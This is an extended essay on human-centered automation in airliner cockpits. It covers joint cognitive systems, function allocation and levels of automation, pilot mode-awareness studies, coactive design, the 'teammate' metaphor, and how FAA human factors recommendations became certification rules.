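The accident rate varies too much to reveal a small safety improvement quickly. Airliners were having two to three accidents per million departures, or roughly 37 a year on about 15 million departures. If these occurred at random, the total would typically vary by about six from year to year. An improvement that prevented one accident in twenty would reduce the total by about two a year, which would take a long time to distinguish from that variation.

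The way the industry divided the cost of modifications made the problem worse. The manufacturer often paid for a modification that a regulator ordered, but the airline often paid for one that the manufacturer only recommended, and might decline it unless an accident forced the airline to act. The team pointed to autopilots and flight directors as a model for better incentives. Airlines had adopted this equipment largely because it made landings in low visibility possible, and it also improved safety.

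The team expected other obstacles too. A company that fixed a safety problem might expose itself to lawsuits, and departments would protect their own authority. Some people believed that specialists could fix the interface after the design was finished, or that more training would make up for a poor design.

The team may have added to the difficulty of getting its recommendations carried out. It argued, as Woods and Sarter later would, that separate small fixes miss the larger problem, and it warned that such fixes might even reduce safety. But a regulator can fund one modification more easily than 51 connected reforms. The team also declined to rank the reforms, partly because it feared that only those at the top would be carried out, and left priorities to a follow-up team. In January 1997, a British minister told Parliament that the FAA had not yet responded to the recommendations (Hansard,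 1997).

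## What is a joint cognitive system?

A joint cognitive system is a group of people and machines that researchers treat as one unit. David Woods and Nadine Sarter, who advised the FAA team, studied cockpits this way. Their approach provides a way to choose between designs that are all described as human-centered, by judging how well the crew and equipment perform together.

### From the 1983 paper to the two books

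Woods and the psychologist Erik Hollnagel began working together in 1979. They set out the idea in a 1983 paper, *Cognitive systems engineering*, reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods (1999). They objected to analyzing people and machines as separate mechanical parts. They wrote that an operator has a mental model of the machine, and that the machine contains an image of the operator, which designers have to match to the real operator. Boeing's assumption that crews would respond correctly to an MCAS malfunction within three seconds was an image of this kind.

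Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), described a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and change its actions. People are cognitive systems, and some machines may be too. Woods argued that a person and a machine working together form another cognitive system, and that the results of this combined system are what matter. In his hypothetical example, a user types data into an expert program, which offers a diagnosis that the user accepts or overrides. The program's designers measure how often it is right. But the user has to enter the program's data and catch its mistakes with little help, so the two together may do worse than the program alone.

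Bade's (2008) review, *Cognitive systems*, describes the 2005 book as mainly Hollnagel's theory and the 2006 book as mainly Woods's practical cases. The books widened the definition of a cognitive system to anything that can use experience to keep its behavior orderly. Hollnagel puts it more simply as a system that can control what it does, and defines a joint cognitive system as two or more systems considered together, at least one of them cognitive. A pilot with an altimeter qualifies, and so does an airline. The definition is so broad that the analyst has to choose the system's boundary to suit the problem.

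Hollnagel and Woods wrote of "co-agency" rather than interaction. Someone studying interaction treats the pilot and the computer as separate and examines what passes between them, such as whether the pilot can read the mode display. At Nagoya the captain did read it, but the combined actions of the crew and the autopilot still put the airplane out of trim. An analyst can see this only by examining both together.

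### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Whenever an airliner slows down to land, its crew has to extend the slats and flaps on its wings at the right speeds, which depend on the plane's weight. If the plane flies too slowly for its wing setting, it may stall. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and pilot, traced in detail how information about these speeds moved through the cockpit of an MD-80.

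About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the airplane's weight from the fuel panel, say 121,600 pounds, and finds the card for 122,000 pounds in a booklet. The card lists 227 knots as the minimum speed with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out, 152 with 15 degrees of flap, and 128 for landing with full flap. The pilot who is not flying props up the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Both pilots then slide four small markers, called speed bugs, around the rims of their airspeed indicators. Later, as the needle falls toward a bug, the flying pilot calls for the next slat or flap setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the handle.

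With the bugs, pilots can see whether a needle is near a marker instead of remembering and comparing numbers. An analyst who starts from a person plus an interface would call the bugs a memory aid, but Hutchins thought this was a mistake because the bugs don't improve the pilots' memories. He called them "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds".

This changes the assessment of a new design. Suppose a computer looks up the speeds and places the markers on both indicators. On its own, the computer is quicker and does not misread a card. But the old procedure produced several copies of the speeds, which the pilots could compare. The card also showed the weight and sat a few inches from the fuel panel, so a pilot could notice that it was the wrong card. With the computer, one wrong weight could put the same error on both indicators. A designer who had studied the whole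 cockpit would know to replace the lost check, perhaps by displaying the weight beside the speeds. Hutchins's analysis gives a second reason for Billings's suggestion that pilots enter or verify these speeds themselves.

Hutchins had watched crews on more than 100 flights, but his account is a stylized description based on an airline's manual. He did not measure how often the extra checks catch an error, so he shows what a new design might lose but not how much the loss would matter.

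### The argument against substitution

The older method was to divide the work between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what each did better. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list implies that designers should give each task to whichever does it better.

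Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that this cannot work, because automation changes the tasks that are left. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) When the FMS calculates a descent path, for example, the pilots have to program and check the computer, which they did not have to do before. They also need new knowledge, and training managers told Woods and Sarter that there was not enough training time to learn some systems.

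In *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002) proposed an "un-Fitts" list of what people and machines need from each other. The table paraphrases it.

| | Limits or strengths | What each needs the other for |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Low sensitivity to context | People keep them suited to the context |
| | Poor at recognizing anomalies | People keep them stable as the world changes |
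| | Adapt little to change | People repair the categories they work with |
| | Unaware that their model of the world is only a model | People keep the model in line with the world |
| People | Highly sensitive to context | Machines keep them informed of events |
| | Good at recognizing anomalies | Machines help correct perceptions that depend on instruments |
| | Adapt to change in pursuit of goals | Machines help them act on a changed situation |
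| | Aware that their model is only a model | Machines compute models for them |

An event on a Qantas A330 in 2008 illustrates the machine half of the un-Fitts list. The airplane's computers acted on false angle-of-attack data, and only the crew could recognize that an airplane in level cruise was not about to stall. But the un-Fitts list shares a fault with Fitts's original, because it still assigns some fixed strengths and weaknesses to people and computers, an idea Dekker and Woods had rejected.

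The best defense of Fitts is de Winter and Dodou's *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011). They point out that Fitts and his colleagues compared people only with "present-day machines" in the 1951 report, and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Fitts and his colleagues also anticipated much of the later criticism. They doubted that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they failed, 32 years before Bainbridge, and they expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their manual skill. The list also matches what industry has done, which is mostly to automate routine tasks and leave planning and diagnosis to people.

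This defends Fitts against the charge of naivety better than it defends his list. De Winter and Dodou concede that the list omits the effects that the rest of the report warned about. They also defend it only as a theory that explains past decisions about automation, whereas a designer needs a guide to new ones. In 1962, Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

### Levels of automation

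Later researchers replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels in 1978.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects in time |
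| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone |

Billings's management by consent is level 5, and management by exception is level 6. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. TCAS, for instance, automates the first two stages and recommends an action, but usually leaves the pilot to carry it out.

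Defenders of this model say that designers can use its predictions. As automation increases, routine performance should improve and workload should fall, but people should do worse when the automation fails. Their performance after a failure should drop most sharply when the machine goes from analyzing information to choosing the action. So if a system is useful but sometimes wrong, the designer should automate the analysis and leave the choice to the person. This advice is more definite than anything in the un-Fitts list. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues supported the predictions. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, cites a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which people did worst after a failure if they had been working with full automation.

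In 2018 a journal devoted an issue to the dispute, described in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. David Kaber, an engineer who had developed one of the scales, opened the issue. He acknowledged that results were inconsistent but thought the levels were useful and that designers had nothing better. He wanted more detailed versions, and in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) he again called for descriptions of how people respond to each level.

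Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that more detail would not help if the concept was faulty. They found that only four of the 18 experiments had tested anyone but students. They added their own study of licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator to those four. The five studies yielded 15 correlations between the degree of automation and performance, workload or situation awareness, and 12 were zero. In the nuclear study, situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the model predicts.

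These figures weaken the case for levels of automation in complex work, but less than they appear to. The method ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so a small study could produce a zero even if automation had a real effect. The predictions seem fairly accurate for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but nobody has shown that they hold for experts.

The levels have also worked poorly in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 study for the FAA which found that several airlines had written rigid levels into their policies and later dropped them. Pilots combine the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle in many ways that cannot be ranked in a single order. Kaliardos (2022), an FAA specialist, explains in *Enough Fluff* that type certification does not use levels either, because evaluators examine potentially hundreds of separate functions and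 a level would hide the details they need.

Dividing up tasks has continued despite this criticism. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a review that treats it as a way to explore trade-offs between possible designs, including their effects on jobs and trust. Michael Rayo of Ohio State University is less comfortable with its return. In a forum post, *Can't we pretty please retire the phrase functional allocation?*, he complains that many AI developers treat a level of automation as both a goal and a description of performance, when it describes at most what the machine can do.

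### Where the school departs from Billings

Billings and the joint-systems researchers had much in common. Woods and Sarter drew on his work in their 1998 report, which they subtitled "Progress on Human-Centered Automation." However, Billings started from the pilot's responsibility, while Hollnagel and Woods started from how well the whole system keeps control when something unexpected happens. Under their premise, who should have authority at a given moment is a design choice that can be judged by its results.

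Woods also worried about responsibility without authority, but he focused on how it affects decisions. A user who can only accept or reject a machine's answer may end up rejecting everything, or may stop deciding because the consequences of wrongly overriding the machine would be too serious. He observed that people who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over responsibility along with authority. Billings could not propose such a transfer because he treated the pilot's legal responsibility as fixed.

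The two starting points lead to different advice about the MD-11's hydraulics. Suppose the fluid leaks away just after takeoff, while the crew is turning, retracting the flaps and talking to a controller. A designer following Billings would have the computer ask for consent before it shut off the pumps. Woods and Sarter's "escalation principle" is an argument against this. Worse trouble requires more monitoring and communication, so any extra work the computer creates comes when the crew has the least time for it. Like the user Woods describes, the pilots would also have to approve the computer's answer on trust or repeat the diagnosis themselves.

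Their reasoning supports letting the computer act at once and show clearly what it has done, which is close to what Douglas built, but only if crews cope better that way in trials, including trials in which a broken sensor falsely indicates a leak. If crews coped worse, it would support having the computer ask for the pilot's consent first. Billings prefers consent because of the pilot's responsibility, so one set of trials would not be enough to overturn his preference.

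### Software operations

The idea spread to medicine and, more recently, to the engineers who keep large websites running. O'Reilly's *Ghosts in the machines* gives the example of Kale, a monitoring system at the online marketplace Etsy. One part of Kale flags unusual measurements but takes no action. When an engineer chooses a graph, the other part searches for graphs with a similar shape, which may point to a common cause. The engineer then makes the diagnosis, with fewer graphs to examine.

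For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Courtney Nash (2024) searched the VOID, a collection she runs of more than 10,000 software incident reports, for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "self-healing". She narrowed the 459 results to 189 and coded the part automation had played in each, such as detecting the problem, contributing to it, hindering the repair or helping to solve it. People had to intervene in 75% of the incidents that involved automation.

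This is good evidence that automation plays several roles in an incident and that engineers still need the skill to step in. It does not mean that automation fails three times out of four, because the collection largely misses automation's successes. When software corrects a fault unaided, there may be no incident to report. The keyword search would also miss reports that describe automation in other words.

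### Can anyone test it?

De Winter and Dodou mainly criticize theories of this kind for being hard to prove wrong and for giving no guidance on whether to automate a given function. They cite Gavan Lintern's view that researchers who abandon function allocation cannot expect engineers to take them seriously, and Sheridan's view that nobody has yet defined human-machine cooperation in useful terms. The criticism is largely right about the general theory. Almost any accident shows a joint system failing to cope, and a manufacturer cannot show a regulator that it has met a requirement such as "the crew and automation shall cope with surprise."

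Jamieson and Skraaning reply that critics of an unsuccessful theory do not have to supply its replacement. That is reasonable in a scientific dispute, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to finish a design. They also warn against making teamwork the new single explanation for everything.

A better reply is that narrower versions of the theory are testable. Woods's standard in 1985 was that a person and a machine together should outperform either alone, which an experimenter can check by testing all three. He and Robert Sorkin also modeled an automatic monitor and a person as two decision makers in series, where the monitor raises an alarm and the person investigates and decides.

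The pair can behave differently from its parts. Suppose a monitor detects 93% of faults and gives a false alarm on 7% of normal checks. If one check in a hundred involves a fault, about one alarm in eight is real. An engineer then makes the monitor more sensitive, so that it detects 99% of faults but gives a false alarm on 31% of normal checks. Now only about one alarm in 32 is real. A busy crew may stop investigating the alarms, as some crews did with early ground proximity warnings, and the pair would then miss more faults than before, even though the monitor misses fewer.

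A regulator could write requirements of this kind, for example that crews in a simulator, given no warning, notice an unexpected stabilizer movement and stop it before it reaches a set angle. Manufacturers could pass or fail this test, which would cover the pilots, the display and the software together. But its designers would have chosen the surprise in advance, and the approach is meant above all for surprises that nobody foresaw.

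## What makes automation a team player?

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) used a survey, observations of training and a simulator experiment to study how well pilots understood the automation on the Boeing 737-300. They found gaps in that understanding, which led Woods and others to ask what automation would need to work with a crew roughly as a good copilot does.

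### What 737 pilots did not know

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 45% agreed that the FMS still had modes or features they did not understand. Previous experience with a similar cockpit seemed to help a great deal, since only 11% of pilots with that experience agreed, compared with 54% of those without it. However, the experienced group had only 19 pilots. Because only 15% of the pilots surveyed replied, and those with experiences to report may have been more likely to do so, the percentages are a poor guide to pilots in general.

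The stories are more useful. There were 54 reports of trouble entering data, many because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software. Another 38 concerned how the FMS calculated a descent, and 28 concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. In one case a controller told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not correct the cruise altitude in the FMS. The airplane reached the point where the display showed the descent beginning, but it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the FMS commanded 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, and the airplane accelerated to its maximum speed.

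Sarter then watched ten crews in 15 training sessions. The crews soon learned the routine procedures, but even late in the course many could not apply what they knew to an unusual situation. A pilot who could describe how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff might not know how that behavior would affect an aborted takeoff.

For the experiment, 20 airline pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown such cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and the controller. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse on the less common tasks.

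| Task | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 left out disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main autothrottle displays during takeoff | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| Leave approach mode after the airplane has captured the path to the runway | 7 knew no method, and 7 more included one that would not work |
| Give the altitude at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew it |

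During an abandoned takeoff below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the levers toward takeoff thrust. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they can move forward again. Three pilots realized they had left out disconnecting the autothrottle when the experimenters asked about it directly. Four answered correctly at once, but one of them could not explain why the step was necessary.

On the final descent, the experimenters also cut off the glide slope, the radio signal that marks the correct path down to the runway. The glide slope indication and the flight director bars then disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

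These results are a better measure of gaps in knowledge than of danger. The pilots described the abandoned takeoff instead of performing it, and a pilot who forgets a step in conversation might still feel the levers move and react in a real cockpit. A second pilot might also catch the mistake. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The experiment explains why such gaps can last, which is that pilots get by with the few modes they know well and seldom meet a situation that exposes what they don't know.

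### Did the A320 do better?

The 737-300 was an early airplane of its kind, so a newer design might have solved the problem. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) studied the confusion between descent angle and descent rate that had contributed to the Strasbourg crash. Twelve airline pilots flew simulated approaches. On one, an experimenter put the autopilot into vertical speed mode instead of flight path angle mode, which made the airplane descend too fast. Ten of the twelve pilots did not notice the high descent rate before the airplane had strayed significantly from its path.

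Sarter and Woods collected accounts of surprises from A320 pilots and then ran a full-mission simulator study. They reported in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000) that mode errors and surprises still occurred, and that pilots seemed to have more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. They thought this might be because the A320's automation did more on its own and its parts affected one another more. A mode error with a simple device usually requires someone to press the wrong thing, but a pilot can cause one by doing nothing when the system can fly a long sequence by itself.

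Automation surprises have remained common, though most are harmless. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) reports a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who each experienced an estimated three surprises a year. In 90% of the cases they described, the airplane did not end up in an undesired state, and only one case led to damage. The pilots had noticed 89% of the surprises themselves, while alerts had caught 7% and the other pilot 5%. Because pilots could not report surprises that went unnoticed, these figures don't show how reliably pilots or alerts detect them.

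### Strong, silent and hard to direct

From what pilots and instructors told them, Woods and Sarter described the automation as "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct when time is short". The 737 provides examples of all three traits. Its autoflight system was strong enough to change modes without an instruction if the speed strayed too far during a climb or descent in vertical speed mode, and the rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically. The vanishing glide slope display is an example of silence, because its disappearance was the only sign of the failure.

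One crew in the survey had trouble directing the system. They were on final descent in approach mode when the controller suddenly told them to stay at their altitude and turn 90 degrees left to avoid other traffic. They tried altitude hold and heading select, but neither mode engaged, so they switched off the whole autoflight system.

Silence does the most harm when automation is compensating for a growing fault, as the autopilot was on the China Airlines 747 in 1985. A human copilot would probably have mentioned that the wings were getting harder to keep level.

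### Observability and directability

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that designers have to build observability and directability into automation from the beginning. Observability means that people can see what the automation is doing and will do next, in relation to the state of whatever it controls, and directability means that they can redirect it fluently when they see a need to. In their view, many systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that lack both.

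Woods and Sarter defined observability by the mental work it takes to get meaning from data, so data can be present in the cockpit without being observable. At Nagoya, the stabilizer's position was available on the center pedestal, but in the dark and away from where the pilots were looking. Woods and Sarter's test was whether a display helps people notice more than they were looking for. The moving map passes, because a pilot who glances at it to check the distance to the next waypoint will also see if the route bends the wrong way. Mode abbreviations fail, because a pilot has to read each one and work out what it implies.

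Woods and Sarter wanted displays that emphasize changes, show what should happen next, and form patterns a pilot can read at a glance. For vertical navigation, this probably meant a side view of the planned descent, which they considered much harder to design than the map. They also warned against adding an alarm for every problem. A tone that sounds whenever the trim moves would mostly signal normal activity, and an alarm set to a fixed limit tends to sound too early or too late. They preferred feedback that builds in stages as the automation nears the limit of its authority, but they left open how software should detect that it is having trouble before it fails.

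A pilot who can see that the automation is about to do the wrong thing still needs a way to change it, so better displays are not enough. Usually the pilot is given an off switch. Woods and Sarter thought this a poor basis for cooperation because either the machine does the whole job without using what the pilot knows, or the pilot does the whole job without the machine's help, often taking over when the situation is already deteriorating. To change the airplane's heading and altitude, the crew that was told to turn left had to give up every other function of the autoflight system, at low altitude and in a hurry.

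Pilots' habits suggest they value something in between. In the 737 experiment, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots used the mode control panel to intercept a radio course at low altitude, while five of the six newer pilots chose the FMS, which took more typing. The panel's modes mostly respond to what the pilot has just asked for. Pilots spoke of the panel as a separate system they could escape to, although engineers had designed it and the FMS as one system.

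Pilots still need an off switch. It is simple, and it works even when the automation is so wrong about the situation that no finer instruction would help. The 737 MAX crews needed to switch the automation off. But if pilots often have to use the off switch, the cockpit lacks better ways to direct the automation.

### The ten challenges

In 2004 Gary Klein, a psychologist known for his work on expert decision making, joined Woods and three researchers at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida to set out what people need from one another when they work together. They began with the "basic compact," a mostly unspoken agreement to work toward shared goals, repair misunderstandings, and give notice before dropping out. A pilot who hands over the controls gives this notice aloud and waits for the other pilot to confirm it.

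The partners must also be able to predict and redirect one another. People who have worked together for years learn each other's habits, but airline pilots often fly with someone they have just met, so they rely on standard procedures and callouts instead.

Finally, the partners need common ground, which is the shared knowledge and assumptions that let them understand each other's messages. They can gradually lose it without anyone noticing. At Strasbourg, the crew apparently entered a number as a descent angle, but the active mode treated it as a descent rate.

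Klein and his colleagues used these requirements to derive ten challenges for automation designers. The table groups the challenges and adds a cockpit example for each group.

| Purpose | Challenges | What meeting them might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Working toward shared goals | Keep to a basic compact; negotiate goals; plan collaboratively | The crew wants to stay high to avoid a storm, and the FMS shows which altitude limits it would then miss |
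| Understanding each other | Model the partners' intentions; be predictable; reveal status and intentions; interpret the partners' signals | The display shows the next mode before it engages, and the system treats a steady push on the column as a sign of disagreement |
| Changing course | Be directable | A pilot changes the heading without losing the programmed approach |
| Using attention sparingly | Help manage attention; keep down the cost of coordination | A minor alert waits until the takeoff is over |

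Some of these are ordinary engineering tasks. A manufacturer could build a display of the next mode with 2004 technology. Designing automation that interprets the crew's behavior or negotiates about goals is far harder. At Nagoya, a steady push on the column meant the pilot wanted to descend, but on other occasions pilots pushed to help the autopilot capture its path. The software would have had to distinguish the two to respond correctly.

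Klein and his colleagues acknowledged that no automation then existing or on the horizon could fully enter into the kind of compact people make, and that future systems might at best join a team as a young child or a novice does. Language models can now discuss a plan in ordinary words, which makes negotiation over goals look much less remote than it did when they wrote. But even if a pilot and a model agree on a descent, the software flying the airplane may not carry it out.

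The challenges also conflict. Automation that adapts to each pilot's style becomes harder to predict, as Billings had feared, and pilots may then hesitate to adapt to it. Every signal that reveals the machine's status takes some of the crew's attention. The list gives no guidance on how to balance these demands.

### Coactive design

Matthew Johnson and colleagues at IHMC and in the Netherlands tried to turn these ideas into a method, coactive design, which they described at length in 2014. They began with interdependence, the ways in which the partners need or could use each other's help, whereas robot designers often begin by asking how much the machine can do alone. They also added predictability as a separate property alongside observability and directability, because people can plan their own actions only if they can foresee the machine's, and vice versa.

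The method's main tool is an interdependence table. The designer divides the job into subtasks, lists the abilities each one requires, and rates how well each partner could perform it alone. The designer then rates how much the other partner could help. That help may be essential, or it may only make the result faster or more reliable. For each combination worth supporting, the designer asks what the partners have to observe, predict and direct. The answers become requirements for the displays, controls and software.

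For example, suppose an airliner is descending through 6,000 feet under FMS guidance when the controller tells the crew by voice to switch to the parallel runway. A shortened table for this late runway change might look like this.

| Subtask | Pilots | Automation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take in the new clearance | Have to do it | Cannot process a spoken clearance | Directability: one action holds the present heading while the pilots make the change |
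| Select the new approach | Can do it but may pick the wrong one | Can list the approaches | Observability: both pilots' maps show the old and new runways together |
| Compute the new path | Too slow by hand | Does it reliably | Predictability: before a pilot confirms, the map shows the next turn and any altitude limit the airplane will miss |
| Check the path against the clearance | Have to do it | Has no record of what the controller said | Observability: the limits appear beside the path |
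| Fly the new path | Can do it, with less attention for other work | Does it reliably | Directability: the pilots can change speed or heading without losing the new approach |
| Decide whether to land | Have to decide but may misjudge in a hurry | Can estimate speed and height further on | Predictability: the display shows early if the airplane will arrive too high or too fast |

The requirement to show the next turn addresses a real problem, because an automated airplane can turn in a direction its pilots don't expect. One of the Dutch pilots described programming a new approach into the FMS while already on the approach, after which the airplane could turn back toward the point where the approach began. The pilot understood why but was still briefly surprised. Near Cali, the crew made an entry meant for a beacon on the approach, but the airplane turned toward a different beacon, far off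 its route, and the crew had much less room to recover.

The table also shows why a more capable computer would not remove the need for coordination. The FMS computes the path better than any pilot, but only the pilots know what the controller said. If designers sped up the computation but left out the preview, the crew could be flying the wrong path sooner.

These requirements can be tested, unlike a general instruction to make the automation a team player. An evaluator could give crews in a simulator a runway change that produces a turn in the wrong direction, and count how many cancel the turn before it begins. However, the table covers only the subtasks its analyst lists, so an analyst who did not think of a voice clearance would not discover the missing check.

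The best-known tests of the method come from robotics. In 2013 an IHMC team that included Johnson used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the American defense research agency DARPA. Operators had to guide a simulated humanoid robot as it walked over rough ground, drove a vehicle and connected a hose. The team's interface let the operator see the robot's planned footsteps before it moved and correct one step without steering the whole walk. IHMC finished first among 26 teams from eight countries. It later came second with a real robot in both the December 2013 trials and the 2015 finals.

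These results are impressive, but a contest can't separate the effect of the design method from that of the team's programming skill or its walking software. Johnson and colleagues made a better comparison in a smaller experiment, in which people worked with a software partner to find and deliver colored blocks in a simulation, and the partner's degree of autonomy varied. More autonomy reduced the person's workload but made the partner harder to follow, and the most autonomous version did not produce the best team. This supports the idea behind coactive design, but delivering blocks is very different from landing an airliner, and none of these tests involved airline pilots.

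### Should anyone call it a teammate?

Shively, Lachter and colleagues at NASA defend the comparison with a human team. Designers and airlines now have to make full use of both people and automation, which the researchers liken to a problem airlines faced about 40 years earlier. After a series of accidents, airlines developed crew resource management, which is training in how to use everyone's knowledge and skills. Sarter and Woods had wanted this training to cover coordination with the automation as well as between pilots.

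The comparison is useful for training pilots but describes the machine less well. A copilot who enters into the basic compact accepts an obligation, and can feel bound by it or be disciplined for breaking it. An FMS accepts no such obligation, and it can alert the crew before it stops working only if an engineer foresaw that kind of failure and wrote the alert.

The 737 experiment gives a hint of the harm this confusion can do. Five of the six pilots in training, and two of the 14 experienced ones, at least once entered a new target and then forgot to engage a mode that would pursue it. Sarter and Woods suggested that the pilots were treating the system like a human colleague, who would know what to do just from hearing the new altitude. They also mentioned a simpler explanation, which is that pilots typed the target on one panel but had to press the mode button on another. If the first explanation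 is even partly right, encouraging pilots to regard the automation as a teammate could make this mistake more common.

Treating automation as a team member also raises a problem of responsibility. When a captain delegates a task to a first officer, the first officer answers for it. Only the people who designed, approved or used a computer can answer for what it does, but describing it as sharing the crew's work makes it easier to say that it shares the blame. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for assuring the safety of artificial intelligence includes avoiding personification among its guiding principles and treats AI as a tool, not a human being.

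Critics also worry that people will trust an automated "teammate" more than it deserves. This is plausible, since people may expect it to notice problems without being asked, as a good colleague would. For cockpits, though, the worry is based more on reasoning than on experiments.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that companies and writers use the phrase "human in the loop" to make automated decisions sound safe without explaining what the human does, much as "greenwashing" makes a product sound clean. They mention teamwork only in passing, noting that the word "collaboration" risks making machines seem human. Their argument also doesn't fully apply to cockpits, because they accept that there is a real loop when a person supervises a machine that senses and acts, as a pilot does with an autopilot.

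But they also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than whichever of them was better alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance when the AI alone was better than the person, and to improve it when the person was better. Many of these pairs failed Woods's standard that a pair should outperform either partner alone.

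Wilson and colleagues want designers to say who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. These requirements come close to observability and directability, and designers can meet them without believing that the machine is a colleague. Most of the ten challenges don't depend on that belief either. Engineers can implement the duty to give notice before dropping out, for instance, and regulators can test it, if it is written as a requirement that the autopilot alert the crew while it still has a set margin of control left.

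The teammate metaphor may still help designers think of requirements they would otherwise miss. A designer who sees the autopilot only as a tool may not ask what it should do when the pilot's actions contradict its settings, a question anyone who has worked with a colleague would ask at once. But Billings reached the same question without the metaphor when he asked for automation that monitors the pilot. Once designers have written the requirement down, they can drop the word "teammate" without losing anything the pilot needs.

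## Which recommendations became certification rules?

Manufacturers can follow Billings or Woods voluntarily, but a regulator can enforce only what is in the airworthiness rules. The FAA's human factors team recommended 51 changes in 1996. Five were complete by 2013, and all five had led to a rule or official guidance. The two rules that matter most for human-centered automation are sections 25.1329 and 25.1302. Section 25.1329, which the FAA rewrote in 2006, governs the autoflight system. Section 25.1302, which it added in 2013, covers the equipment pilots use in the cockpit.

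### The 51 recommendations in 2013

PARC/CAST (2013), a joint working group of the FAA and the aviation industry, commented on the status of each recommendation but gave no totals. In the table, a recommendation counts as completed only if the group used that word for the main thing the 1996 team had asked for.

| Status | Number | Basis for the sorting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 5 | The group called the main action completed | Update the autopilot rule |
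| Partly done | 38 | The group reported some action but did not call it complete | Share safety data across the industry |
| Ad hoc | 3 | The group used this term | Teach air traffic staff what automated airplanes can do |
| Not addressed | 3 | The group reported no real action | Standardize switches, modes and displays |
| Unknown | 2 | The group wrote "Unknown" or gave no status | Teach airline safety and training managers about human factors |

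One of the five items counted as completed is doubtful. The team had asked for revisions to three rules, but the group's comment covers only the rules on cockpit alerts and flight directors, not the one on reporting automation failures.

The "partly done" row is also open to dispute. For seven of its recommendations, the group cited the publication of section 25.1302, and counting those as finished would raise the completed total to 12. It is fair to count the proposal to evaluate designs for the errors they induce, since the rule requires something close to it. But the rule does not mention the proposals that manufacturers make human factors a core discipline and that cockpit messages suit crews whose first language is not English, so counting those is generous.

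On either count, recommendations for specific rule changes were the most likely to be carried out. Four of the five completed items concern autopilots, flight directors or alerts, and the fifth led to a requirement for terrain warning equipment. None of the ten recommendations on communication and coordination was complete, and on the strict count neither were any of the 13 on knowledge and skills. The group wrote that standardization "isn't really being addressed" for airliners, although the position of the go lever had contributed to the Nagoya accident. It wrote that incentives for safer design had "limited implementation". The FAA's certification service had hired several human factors specialists but had trouble replacing those who left.

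This pattern arises partly because a rule is finished when the FAA publishes it, while staffing and data sharing require continuing work. The FAA can also amend its own rules, but it cannot make competing manufacturers agree on switch placement.

Even the rules took a long time to complete. The FAA (1997) gave an advisory working group 18 months to work on the autopilot rule, but the final rule did not appear until April 2006.

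### What the autopilot rule requires

The old rule required a way to disengage the autopilot quickly, but it did not cover a pilot pushing against an engaged autopilot. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), which proposed the new rule, explained that designers had assumed pilots would always disconnect first. It described the danger as a "jackknife", in which the stabilizer and elevator oppose each other, as they did at Nagoya.

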